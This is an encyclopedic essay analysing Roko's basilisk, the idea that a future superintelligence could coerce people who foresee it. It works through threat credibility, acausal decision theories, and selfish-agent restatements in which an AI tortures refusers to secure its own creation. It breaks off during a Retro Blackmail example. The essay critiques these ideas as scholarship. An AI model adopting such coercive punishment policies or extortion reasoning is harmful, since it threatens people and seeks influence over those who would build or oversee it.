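# Extortion by future superintelligences: whether a powerful agent could coerce people who merely anticipate it

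## What a threat from a future agent would involve

Extortion by a future superintelligence is a hypothetical form of coercion in which an artificial agent that does not yet exist influences people alive today because they foresee that it might punish those who did not help it. A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known version dates from 2010. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a forum user called Roko argued that year that such an agent would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it and had not worked to create it. Most of the tools for judging the idea are older and come from bargaining theory, which deals with what makes a threat believable, and decision theory, which deals with how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice.

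A donor knows that a superintelligence may one day exist. She could give part of her income to the people trying to build it or keep the money. Nobody has contacted her or demanded anything, but she has worked out for herself that the agent, once built, might search old records for people who knew about it and gave nothing, and hurt them. Does that possibility give her a reason to pay?

### Threats, offers and warnings

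Philosophers who write about coercion mostly start from Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, one person coerces another when they communicate a credible claim that a choice will have an unwelcome consequence, and the other person avoids that choice partly to escape the consequence. On this account, coercion requires a message that the target believes, and the donor has received no message.

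An offer has the same form as a threat: do this and I will do that, otherwise I will not. It is a threat if refusing would leave the target worse off than if no one had made any demand. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse is threatening her, because she could normally keep it and come to no harm. A holiday salesman is only making an offer, because a customer who declines goes without a holiday, as she would have anyway.

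The comparison point can be hard to fix. Kiener's *Coercion* retells Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating in return for a service. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. The same problem could arise with a superintelligence. If it would treat everyone decently when it had no scheme to influence them, then punishing the donor is a threat. If it would make life miserable for everyone except its early supporters, it is closer to offering protection in exchange for support.

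A warning reports a danger that exists whether or not the speaker mentions it, whereas a threat creates the danger. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson gives the example of someone who learns that a third person plans to beat you up if you do a certain thing, and who tells you so. Similarly, a prediction that the agent would eliminate non-donors for reasons of its own, such as wanting their resources, is a warning, and the donor should weigh it as she would a flood forecast. It is extortion only if the agent would have no reason to harm her apart from the influence that the prospect of harm has on her. In Anderson's terms, a person who describes the agent's plans to others is giving a warning, true or false, about someone else's threat.

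### The extortion game

The situation reduces to a game in three steps:

1. The agent adopts a policy of punishing people who refuse to help, or it does not. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what one does in each situation.
2. The target complies or refuses.
3. If the target has refused, the agent follows through, meaning that it inflicts the harm, or it lets the matter drop.

With a future agent, the donor makes her choice before the agent exists, so the steps do not happen in this order. Step 1 comes first only in the sense that her choice responds to the policy she expects the agent to follow.

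The payoffs below are invented, and each party's are on its own scale.

| Outcome | Agent | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | +50 | −10 |
| Target refuses, agent punishes | −5 | −100 |
| Target refuses, agent does not punish | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the policy wins compliance from someone who would otherwise have refused, and assume that the agent always follows through. On average, the agent gains q × 50 from compliance and loses (1 − q) × 5 by carrying out punishments. It comes out ahead if q × 50 > (1 − q) × 5, or q > 1/11 (about 9%), because one success offsets ten punishments. People who would have helped anyway do not count towards q, because the agent would have had their help without the policy.

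Let r be the chance that the target suffers the punishment if she refuses, and c the chance that she suffers it even if she complies. Her expected loss is 100r if she refuses and 10 + 100c if she complies, so she has reason to comply only if refusing raises her chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points (r − c > 0.10).

Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that a threat deters in proportion to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. An agent that would punish the donor with probability 40% if she refused and 35% if she paid would be terrifying, but would give her no adequate reason to pay. Myerson adds that stronger countries tend to have more trouble making their restraint credible, because others suspect that they will use their strength whatever anyone does. If this carries over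 to a superintelligence, it would face an extreme version of the problem, since the donor must believe both that it would hurt her for refusing and that it would leave her alone if she paid.

The probability r accounts for everything she is unsure about. If she gives the agent a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of having this policy if it does exist, then r is at most 10%, so she is already at the point where complying stops making sense.

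Making the punishment worse shrinks the gap she needs. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to a tenth of one point. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, accepted that no threat is too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. The threat's credibility does not depend on the punishment hurting the target twenty times as much as it hurts the agent. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues against the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out, and Schelling had already pointed out that someone can threaten to smash an old car with a new one.

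### Commitment, and the signal that cannot be sent

The weak point of the game is step 3, when the target has already refused and punishing her would lower the agent's payoff by 5 and gain it nothing. Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. A country that says it will fight if attacked is usually just describing what it would want to do anyway. A person who threatens to ram any car that does not give way would not want to do it when the time came. Extortion is a threat of the second kind, and a target who recognizes this will expect the agent not to punish her, and will refuse.

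A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out. If the threatener would rather not, it can make the threat credible only through commitment, which means binding itself now to an act it may later have no reason to perform. Schelling listed several ways to do this, including staking a reputation on following through, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Each changes what the threatener stands to lose. If the agent in the game had posted a bond of 6 that it forfeits by relenting, it would lose 6 by relenting and only 5 by punishing. A commitment that works also takes little from the threatener, since it never has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

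Most threateners gain some credibility from the record of others like them. Anderson observes that muggers and police officers seldom have to prove that they mean it, because everyone knows what earlier ones have done. A first superintelligence would have no predecessors whose record could make its threats credible.

The target must also learn of both the threat and the commitment from the threatener before deciding what to do. Schelling's examples are a racketeer who cannot sell protection if he never finds his customer at home, and a kidnapper who cannot collect a ransom if he cannot contact the family. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* gives troops moving up to a border as an example of a threat communicated without words.

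The future agent cannot send the donor a threat or post a bond to make it credible, because it does not exist when she decides and its later signals cannot travel back in time. She can rely only on her own or other people's reasoning about what such an agent would do. By the time the agent could punish her, she has already decided, and nothing it does can change her decision. The threat can therefore work only if her choice and the agent's are connected by something other than a signal.

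### Influence without a signal

Decision theorists have described such a connection, called acausal influence, in which two agents' choices are linked because one models the other or because both reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, even though the calculators aren't physically connected.

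Their simplest case with people is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can affect what the other does, but both know they will make the same choice.

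In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced in 1969, a prediction connects the player's choice to the contents of an opaque box. The player may take only that box, or both it and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

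Four theories of rational choice matter for the threat from the future, and they part ways over these two cases.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, the million is either already in the box or not, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way, so a CDT agent takes both and usually leaves with only $1,000. It also defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gives it a better outcome whichever choice the twin makes.

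Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would most want to learn it had performed. An agent following EDT takes only the opaque box, because its expected winnings are $990,000 if it does and $11,000 if it takes both. It also cooperates with its twin, because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, including inside a predictor's model. An FDT agent also takes one box and cooperates, but for a different reason than an EDT agent. The two would act differently if smoking were harmless but a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer. The EDT agent would abstain because smoking would be evidence that it had the lesion, while the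 FDT agent would smoke because the lesion does not model anyone's decision.

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) traces UDT to two ideas: choosing whole policies instead of single acts, and treating every copy of one's decision algorithm as giving the same output. An agent using UDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

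The policy idea makes a difference when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) works through this version. CDT and EDT take both boxes, since the player can now see what is there. FDT and UDT still take only the second, because the predictor fills it for players with that policy. The paper treats FDT and UDT as relying on much the same notion of dependence, but notes that neither has a full formal definition.

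At step 3 of the extortion game, the future agent is in a similar position, since it can see that the donor refused. An agent that follows CDT does not punish her and saves its 5. One that follows EDT does the same, because punishing her would give it no new evidence about a choice it already knows. An agent that follows UDT or FDT might still punish her if a policy of punishing looked best from the earlier standpoint, when her choice still depended on what she predicted. An example on LessWrong involves an earlier agent, Alice, who knows the source code of a later agent, Bob. If Bob runs CDT, Alice can read in the code that he will not punish her, so he cannot coerce her. If he runs UDT or FDT, her accurate model of him is in effect a copy of him, and his policy can affect her decision before he exists.

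The model does not have to be perfect. With Newcomb's payoffs, taking one box has higher expected winnings once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein argue that programmers who can predict an AI system with 90% accuracy already put it in a problem of this type. But it is far from settled that a rational agent should reason this way. Many decision theorists defend CDT and say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. MacDermott and colleagues also point out a central gap in FDT, which is that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what depends on its decision procedure in the required sense.

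### What the threat needs

For the donor to have a reason to pay, four things have to hold together:

1. The target can foresee the agent's policy. Her prediction has to do all the work that a message does in ordinary extortion, and it has to separate the two choices by more than 10 percentage points. A general dread of powerful machines does not do that, since it hangs over her whether she pays or not.
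2. The agent's policy depends on being foreseen. If the agent would harm the same people regardless of what they could predict, it is a danger and not an extortionist. If it decides afterwards on the consequences alone, it keeps its 5.
3. The gain exceeds the cost. With the numbers above, the policy must win over about one in eleven of the people who would otherwise refuse. If punishing cost the agent 50 instead of 5, it would have to win over half of them.
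4. The punishment reaches the target. She may be long dead when the agent arrives. Unless it can still harm her, or something she cares about, the 100 in the table is a zero, and no amount of resolve on the agent's part gives her a reason to pay.

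## The argument that such a threat could work

Roko built his argument around a well-meaning agent. According to RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, he posted on 22 July 2010 about a difficulty facing donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which wanted the first superintelligence to be safe. Some donors had given away so much that their partners threatened to leave. On 23 July he posted an answer, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He set out the core of the threat from the future in one paragraph of that post and developed it in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, then deleted the thread, so any list of Roko's premises is partly a reconstruction.

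### Roko's premises

The agent in the post was the one the institute hoped to build. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would jointly want if they had worked out their values consistently and had room to improve them. Roko assumed that an agent with this goal would add up everyone's welfare and try to make the total as large as possible. From there the argument runs as follows:

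1. The agent wants to exist as early as possible. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved them.
2. Money helps. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and gifts towards reducing it make a benevolent superintelligence more likely to arrive.
3. The prospect of punishment makes some people give more.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes people who held back. Roko wrote that it may have committed itself to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their entire disposable income.
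5. Donors can work this out now, so the expectation moves them before the agent exists.

The first premise is meant to explain how a benevolent agent could be cruel. If the policy brought the agent's arrival forward by one day and so prevented 150,000 deaths, the agent could do 10,000 people ten times as much harm as death would, equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and the policy would still do more good than harm. Roko called such punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". A utilitarian judges acts only by total welfare. He pictured a future of plenty for people who had ignored existential risk and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce it.

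He expected readers to doubt the third premise, since it seems unlikely that anyone would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the institute had worried about it to the point of having nightmares. This is thin evidence, because it concerns a single person and doesn't show that fear would lead to the donations the agent needs.

The fourth premise could hold even though an agent cannot commit itself to anything before it exists. Roko said only that CEV might behave this way "if it were an acausal decision-maker", which covers an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it never has to bind itself at a particular moment.

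### Why the targets were people who had thought about it

Someone who has never imagined the agent cannot respond to its policy. Punishing him would lower the agent's payoff by 5 in the extortion game, and the threat would have gained it nothing, so the agent's best policy is to leave him alone. Roko argued that the agent would particularly target people who had considered this very argument, since they had a better chance of simulating its source code in their heads and so of seeing the threat.

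If Roko was right, reading his post could move a person from the group the agent would ignore into the group it would threaten. The name "basilisk" refers to this danger. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" applied the word to an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Roko added that a donor who gives more out of fear makes the agent more likely to want to punish people like her. In the game's terms, every person who pays because of the policy raises q, the share of would-be refusers whom the policy persuades to pay.

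Roko's description of the targets is broader than his reasoning supports. Many people in 2010 knew about existential risk but had never imagined an agent that would punish them over it. The policy could not have influenced them, so an agent that punished only to influence people would have to exempt them too.

### What Roko wanted people to conclude

Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, says that Roko was arguing against building an agent of this design, because it would torture people who didn't donate. Many later accounts instead present the argument as an appeal for money. The prediction that such an agent would torture people can be used to argue either for obeying it or against building it.

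In the comments, Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates and no extra donations. Roko agreed, replying, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that would not let the agent use punishment to motivate people working to reduce existential risk.

Roko's post also included a cheap way for worried donors to comply. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A donor would buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving away all the winnings. In some branch he would win and pay, and Roko thought this would fulfill his obligation in every branch. The agent seems to have little reason to accept this. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so averaged over the branches, the cause would receive less than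 the price of the ticket instead of the donor's whole disposable income.

The advice against building the agent points to a second way for the target to escape punishment. Besides complying, she can help make sure that the agent never exists. Ordinary extortion victims rarely have this option, and a threat that frightens people into taking it defeats the agent's purpose.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's article reduces the argument to two agents who know each other's source code, Alice and a later agent, Bob. Alice is certain that Bob will one day exist, and she can leave him a large sum of money. Bob is a program that does things she likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. The core of the argument does not depend on CEV, donors or existential risk.

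The payoffs here are those of the extortion game, leaving out any reward for paying. Alice reads Bob's code and sees that she will lose 100 if she refuses and 10 if she pays, so she pays, and Bob gains 50. He has sent her nothing, and he doesn't have to do anything unpleasant because she never refuses.

Even if Alice used causal decision theory (CDT), she would pay, because her payment comes before Bob's response and causes it. Bob is the one who has to reason in an unusual way. When he decides how to treat people who refused him, Alice has already made her decision, yet he must still treat his policy as bearing on it.

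If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he won't punish Alice for refusing, because he would lose 5 by doing so. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money and Bob ends up with 0. His threat could work only if someone else had programmed him to punish refusals.

Now suppose Bob runs UDT and compares whole policies. If his calculation gives "punish refusers", Alice's model of him gives the same result, and she pays. If it gives "let them go", she sees that in her model and refuses. The first policy is worth 50 to Bob and the second 0, so he adopts the first.

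Bob can do this only because he expects, from what he knows about Alice, that she will pay whenever she sees a punisher. If he saw from her source code that she would refuse either way, punishing would be worth −5 to him and letting her go would be worth 0. The simple story treats Bob's policy as a choice and Alice's response as fixed, even though both are programs that can read each other. Much of the later dispute is about whether this asymmetry is justified.

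The mechanism behind the threat is hard to dismiss because cooperation can rest on it too. Keeping a promise after receiving the benefit no longer serves an agent's immediate interest, and neither does carrying out a costly threat. Yudkowsky rejected Roko's conclusion, but he wrote in 2014 that the first objection most people think of, that a future agent gains nothing by punishing, relies on causal decision theory (CDT). He added that most of the reasons philosophers have given for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are implicitly reasons to doubt that objection. Anyone who thinks identical twins in separate rooms should cooperate in such a dilemma therefore needs a different objection to the extortion case. They may well find one, since LessWrong's article notes that nobody has formally shown that the decision theories that favor cooperation here also give in to blackmail.

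### How much compliance the policy needs

A policy of punishing those who refuse can benefit the agent even if most people ignore the threat. With the payoffs of the extortion game, the policy breaks even when about 9% of people comply. Suppose 1,000 people can foresee the agent and would give nothing if it had no such policy. If the policy persuades 200 of them to comply, the agent gains 10,000 and loses 4,000 by punishing the rest.

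The threat can also work if Alice is poor at reading Bob. Suppose she pays exactly when she concludes that he is a punisher, and her conclusion is right with probability a, whichever kind of agent he is. A punishing Bob then expects 50a − 5(1 − a). A lenient Bob is paid only when she misreads him, so he expects 50(1 − a). Punishing is the better policy if a is greater than 55/105, or about 52%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

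For the target, a severe enough punishment can make up for a low probability. After the post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and he put the chance of the harm that worried him at something like 1 in 500. If paying would remove that chance entirely, a donor has reason to pay once the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as paying. A living hell might well be that bad, even compared with giving up all of one's spare income.

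The argument therefore has some initial plausibility, but both thresholds assume that Alice's payment depends on what Bob would really do. If she is so frightened that she pays whether or not she thinks he would punish her, Bob gets his 50 under either policy and gains nothing by punishing. Similarly, if some of the 1,000 people pay out of general dread and the rest refuse whatever they conclude about the agent, the agent does best by taking the money and punishing nobody. The 9% must consist of people who would have kept their money if the agent had been lenient.

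### Later restatements

Defenders have most changed the part of the argument that was easiest to attack, the claim that a benevolent agent would torture people. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no agent following CEV would do this, since torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. Roko had assumed that the agent would care only about total welfare, but people's considered values may forbid some ways of increasing it. Yudkowsky also said that he had never regarded CEV as the important part. He was worried about the whole class of similar scenarios, some of which might survive the objections to Roko's.

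A later version of the argument drops the assumption that the agent is benevolent. The agent has some goal of its own, which it can pursue only in worlds where it exists, and it adopts the policy because frightened people will help create it in more worlds. This agent needs no moral excuse for torture. It also has more to gain than a benevolent agent that would only be created sooner, because its own existence is at stake.

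The change creates a problem that the version's defenders tend to overlook. Roko's donors already wanted the agent to exist, and the threat was only meant to make them give more towards something they valued. Nobody has an independent reason to want the selfish agent. Its targets would be helping to create something they regard as a disaster for everyone, including themselves, and they could avoid punishment just as well by blocking it as by serving it. The threat works on them only if they believe that others will probably build the agent anyway.

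The same defender answers the complaint that punishment wastes resources by suggesting that the agent could follow through in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the worlds in which it exists. If it punishes refusers 1% of the time, and makes the punishment 100 times worse without using more resources to inflict it, the target's expected loss stays the same. The agent's expected loss falls from 5 to 0.05, and the policy is worthwhile for the agent if it wins over about one person in a thousand. But reducing the loss doesn't give the agent a reason to accept it once the target has refused, which was the original difficulty.

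Another restatement starts from the people whom the argument has frightened. The defender says that many of them remain disturbed after reading the counterarguments, and that some seem likely to act on their fear even though they do not want the agent to exist. Whether punishing would benefit the agent depends on what people expect, and either expectation would tend to confirm itself. Punishing is worthwhile if people expect it and comply, but not if they expect none and refuse. The existence of frightened people is supposed to make the first outcome more likely.

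This is partly right. With these payoffs, and an agent that applies one policy to everybody, there are two stable outcomes, one on each side of the 9% line. But the targets are in a better position than the defender suggests by comparing it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person would like everyone to refuse but dares not refuse alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Here, a person who expects the others to refuse does best by refusing too, because the agent then has no reason to adopt the policy and she saves her 10. The targets' problem is trusting one another to refuse, which is easier to solve than a conflict of interest.

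The argument requires people's beliefs about the agent to depend on what it actually does, and fear alone cannot establish this, as in the case of the frightened Alice. Fear shows that people respond to what they believe about the agent. But the agent gains by actually punishing only if they would have believed something different had it been lenient. People frightened by a forum post in 2010 would have been just as frightened whatever a real superintelligence later did.

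The defender tries to close this gap by arguing that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it punishes people. He argues that the relevant reasoning is short enough for a human to follow, so the human and the agent work through the same few steps and must reach the same answer. If the agent could find a reason to discard those steps, he says, then the human was mistaken to think them sound. This is the most ambitious claim in any of the restatements. But a superintelligence might have such a reason, because it might know of a consideration that no human has thought of, and a person who has reproduced the short argument cannot tell whether the agent's reasoning ends there.

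Proponents usually end with an appeal to caution, arguing that even someone who gives the scenario a probability of only 0.1% would regret having ignored it. But the case for complying depends on how much refusing raises the chance of punishment, and another possible agent might punish people for helping the first. RationalWiki reports that by 2020 Roko himself was comparing his argument to Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the stakes are so high. He thought both failed because there are many possible gods and they make conflicting demands.

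### The premises in dispute

The argument doesn't depend much on the agent being benevolent, since the selfish version drops that assumption, or on its wanting to exist sooner. The premises in the table are harder to do without.

| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| The agent would punish a target who had already refused | People who hold that no rational agent would carry the threat out |
| The policy would win over enough people to repay its cost | People who hold that refusing in advance removes the reason to threaten |
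| What targets expect depends on what the agent would really do | Yudkowsky, who doubts that anyone on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed in this way |
| The punishment would fall on the target or on something she cares about | People who would not regard a simulated copy of themselves, the usual victim in these scenarios, as the same person |

People who think refusal may fail doubt that a target can always reduce the compliance rate to zero by resolving to refuse. If they are right, the second premise still holds in at least some cases. They do not deny any of the four premises outright.

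## The view that a rational agent would not carry the threat out

Most people's first objection to the argument is that a rational agent would not punish the donor. By the time the agent exists, she has already kept her money, so punishing her would lower the agent's payoff by 5 without making it arrive any sooner. According to LessWrong, commenters made this objection to Roko's post in 2010, adding that the agent would see torturing people for past decisions as a waste of resources.

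### Working the game backwards

Game theorists make the objection precise with backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. In the extortion game, the agent moves last. If the target has refused, the agent gets −5 by punishing and 0 by not punishing, so it does not punish. The target can foresee this, and she refuses because she would lose 10 by complying and nothing by refusing. The agent can foresee her refusal, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that will gain it nothing.

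The game has a second solution that looks just as good at first. Suppose the agent's policy is to punish refusal and the target complies. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The target would go from −10 to −100 by refusing. The agent already gets its 50, and its policy doesn't reduce that payoff because the target never refuses.

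In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) describe the same two solutions in a game between a monopolist and a new competitor. They find the second implausible because the competitor would have to expect the monopolist to do something it would not want to do when the time came. They therefore require each player to be willing to carry out its strategy at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. The only solution of the extortion game that passes this test is the one in which the target keeps her money.

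The objection is stronger against a future agent than against a kidnapper, because step 3 is the only move the agent ever makes.

### When punishing pays because others are watching

Real threateners do sometimes carry out threats that harm themselves too, and they can gain overall by doing so. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) poses a puzzle about such threats. A chain store has branches in several towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the store earns more than 1 in a town where the competitor stays out, 0 where the store shares the market, and −1 where it fights a price war. It seems sensible for the store to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

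Backward induction, however, implies that every competitor enters and the store never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the store shares the market. The second-to-last competitor knows that a price war in its town would not change what happens in the last one, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten called the clash between this result and plausible behavior a paradox, and he thought that explaining how people act would take a theory of limited rationality.

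Kreps and Wilson found an explanation that keeps the players rational. They assumed that competitors see a small chance that the store is the kind that gains from a price war. A store that loses by fighting then has a reason to fight anyway, since sharing a market even once would prove to everyone that it is not that kind.

Even a small doubt can deter most competitors. In their worked example, competitors initially assign a 10% probability to the store being the tough kind, and each gains 0.5 by entering unopposed and loses 0.5 in a price war. With 20 towns, their formula implies that the first 17 competitors would stay out and only the last three might enter. With a doubt of 1%, the first 14 would still stay out.

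The same logic applies to extortion. Punishing a refuser leaves the agent 5 units worse off and each act of compliance leaves it 50 units better off, so punishing is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of later compliers by more than 0.1. An agent with many future targets could easily achieve that. A rational agent may therefore punish people for what they have already done. The objection has to be that this particular agent's punishments would not influence anyone whose compliance it still needs.

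### Who would be watching a superintelligence

The people Roko's threat was meant to influence cannot be the audience for the punishment, because they made their decisions before the agent existed and so never saw it punish anyone.

People alive after the agent's arrival could see it carry out the threat, and it might want things from them, especially if it still depended on human technicians and power stations. But it could frighten them more effectively by punishing someone who had just disobeyed it than by hurting people who had failed to donate decades earlier, and it would need only a few victims for a demonstration. As it grew more powerful, it would need less from people, so its reputation among them would matter less.

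Other superintelligences would be a more important audience, but they would learn little from watching the agent hurt helpless people while losing almost nothing itself. A rival would want to know whether the agent would fight when fighting meant heavy losses. A reputation for toughness is also not clearly an asset among equals. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson give both sides a reputation to protect, and each may keep fighting even when both are virtually certain to lose in the short run.

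The agent might also suspect that it is living in a simulation. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that an AI system with this belief would have a reason to behave as it thinks the simulators want, because they might otherwise switch it off. The agent would then have a reason to spare the donor, unless it thought the simulators approved of cruelty. Casper adds that the belief could fade if no simulator seemed to intervene.

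The remaining case is an agent like the tough store, which gains from punishing refusers whether or not anyone is watching. The donor can't use backward induction to rule out punishment by such an agent. The agent would be dangerous, but not an extortionist, and its taste for punishment would have to come from somewhere, most obviously from the people who built it.

### Punishment installed by human builders

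Suppose a group announces that it is building a superintelligence and will program it to punish everyone who heard the announcement and did not help. The builders exist now and their message reaches the target before she decides, so the threat needs no acausal influence. The group makes the threat and the machine is its means of carrying it out, much as Schelling's threatener hands the matter to an agent whose pay depends on doing so. Even a target who follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore has to take the threat seriously.

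Backward induction is still a problem, but now for the builders. By the time they are about to finish, the donors have already paid or refused, so installing the punishment would raise no more money. The builders could save themselves work by leaving it out, and they might also be nervous about switching on a very powerful machine with a goal of hurting people. To make the threat credible, they would have to build the punishment in so early and so deeply that they could not remove it, and prove this to outsiders.

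The target must also think that this group will succeed. If she gives it a 5% chance of building the first superintelligence, refusing raises her chance of punishment by at most 5 percentage points. With the original payoffs, giving in would be worthwhile only if refusing raised that chance by 10 points. A worse punishment would lower that threshold, but it would also give everyone outside the group a stronger reason to stop the project, and the police can find the builders.

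### Threats that were rational to make

An agent with no audience and no built-in taste for punishment could follow through only if a threat can be rational to carry out simply because it was rational to make. Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, traces the problem to strategists of the 1950s, who accepted that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could still be rational. Their position leaves open what a rational leader should do if the threat fails.

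In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that a good reason for making a threat does not become a reason for carrying it out. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that the nation could be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to act on it.

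He also argued that a leader who is both rational and good could not form the intention. To intend an act rationally, a person must be moved by reasons for doing it, and this leader knows that he will have conclusive reasons against retaliating. The leader has an excellent reason to want the intention, but he could acquire it only by making himself less rational or less good.

David Gauthier took the opposite side. His reasoning is easiest to follow in a case about help that he adapts from Hume in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week after that. Both do better if they harvest together. The neighbor will help first if he believes the farmer will help him in return, and the neighbor is good at spotting insincerity. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, returning the help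 will only leave him worse off.

If the farmer always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he won't return the help. The neighbor can see this, so both men harvest alone and do worse. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood what he has reason to do, and that he should compare whole courses of action. The best one open to him is to sincerely assure the neighbor that he will return the help, and then do so. Breaking the assurance would be better still, but he cannot sincerely give an assurance he plans to break.

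Gauthier considers an objector who agrees that the farmer should convince himself that he has good reason to return the help, but who says that this belief would be false. On the objector's view, the farmer would be rationally making himself irrational. Gauthier suggests that the objector might be Derek Parfit, though he does not examine how closely Parfit's arguments match. In the case of extortion, an agent could on this view have good reason to turn itself into one that punishes, even though the punishing would still be irrational. The donor would suffer just as much whether or not the punishment was rational, so what matters to her is whether the agent ever had a reason to make the change.

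Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka, although he thought most of Gauthier's paper was right.

In 1984 Gauthier defended carrying out failed threats as well as keeping assurances, but by 1994 he defended only keeping assurances. The two cases differ because a farmer who returns help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas an agent that punishes a refuser ends up with −5 instead of the 0 it would have had if it had never threatened anyone. Someone can therefore think that farmers should return help and that twins should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without thinking that an agent should carry out a failed threat.

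A defender of the threat could answer that the agent should add up the results for all its targets. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, most of the threats failed, but the policy still left the agent 6,000 ahead, so it was worth having by the farmer's standard.

Gauthier's reasoning does not fully apply to Roko's agent. The farmer has a reason to return the help because he gave an assurance that he would and chose a course of action that included doing so. The future agent never issued a threat, and the donors had all decided whether to give before it made its first decision. It has a policy to honor only if a rational agent is bound by what it *would have* chosen at a time when it did not exist.

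### What a CDT agent would change about itself

A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own decision procedure. If CDT prevents it from making useful threats, it might replace CDT with another decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would, but only for the future.

Their example is a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because this will cause both copies to cooperate. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it declines, because the change can no longer affect the other copy. In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for copies and predictions made after that point, but it will still do badly in situations that began earlier.

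A CDT superintelligence switched on in 2040 might rewrite itself that same day to carry out its threats, because people who study it from then on will see the change and respond to it. It has no reason to extend this to threats against people who formed their expectations in 2010, since nothing it does in 2040 can change what they expected. The ability to rewrite itself therefore makes a CDT agent more dangerous to the people who live alongside it, but not to the donor.

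Soares and Fallenstein consider this blind spot a serious defect and illustrate it with a case they call Retro Blackmail, in which the AI system is the victim. An honest researcher gets a copy of the system's original source code and has a computer virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the system pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself.

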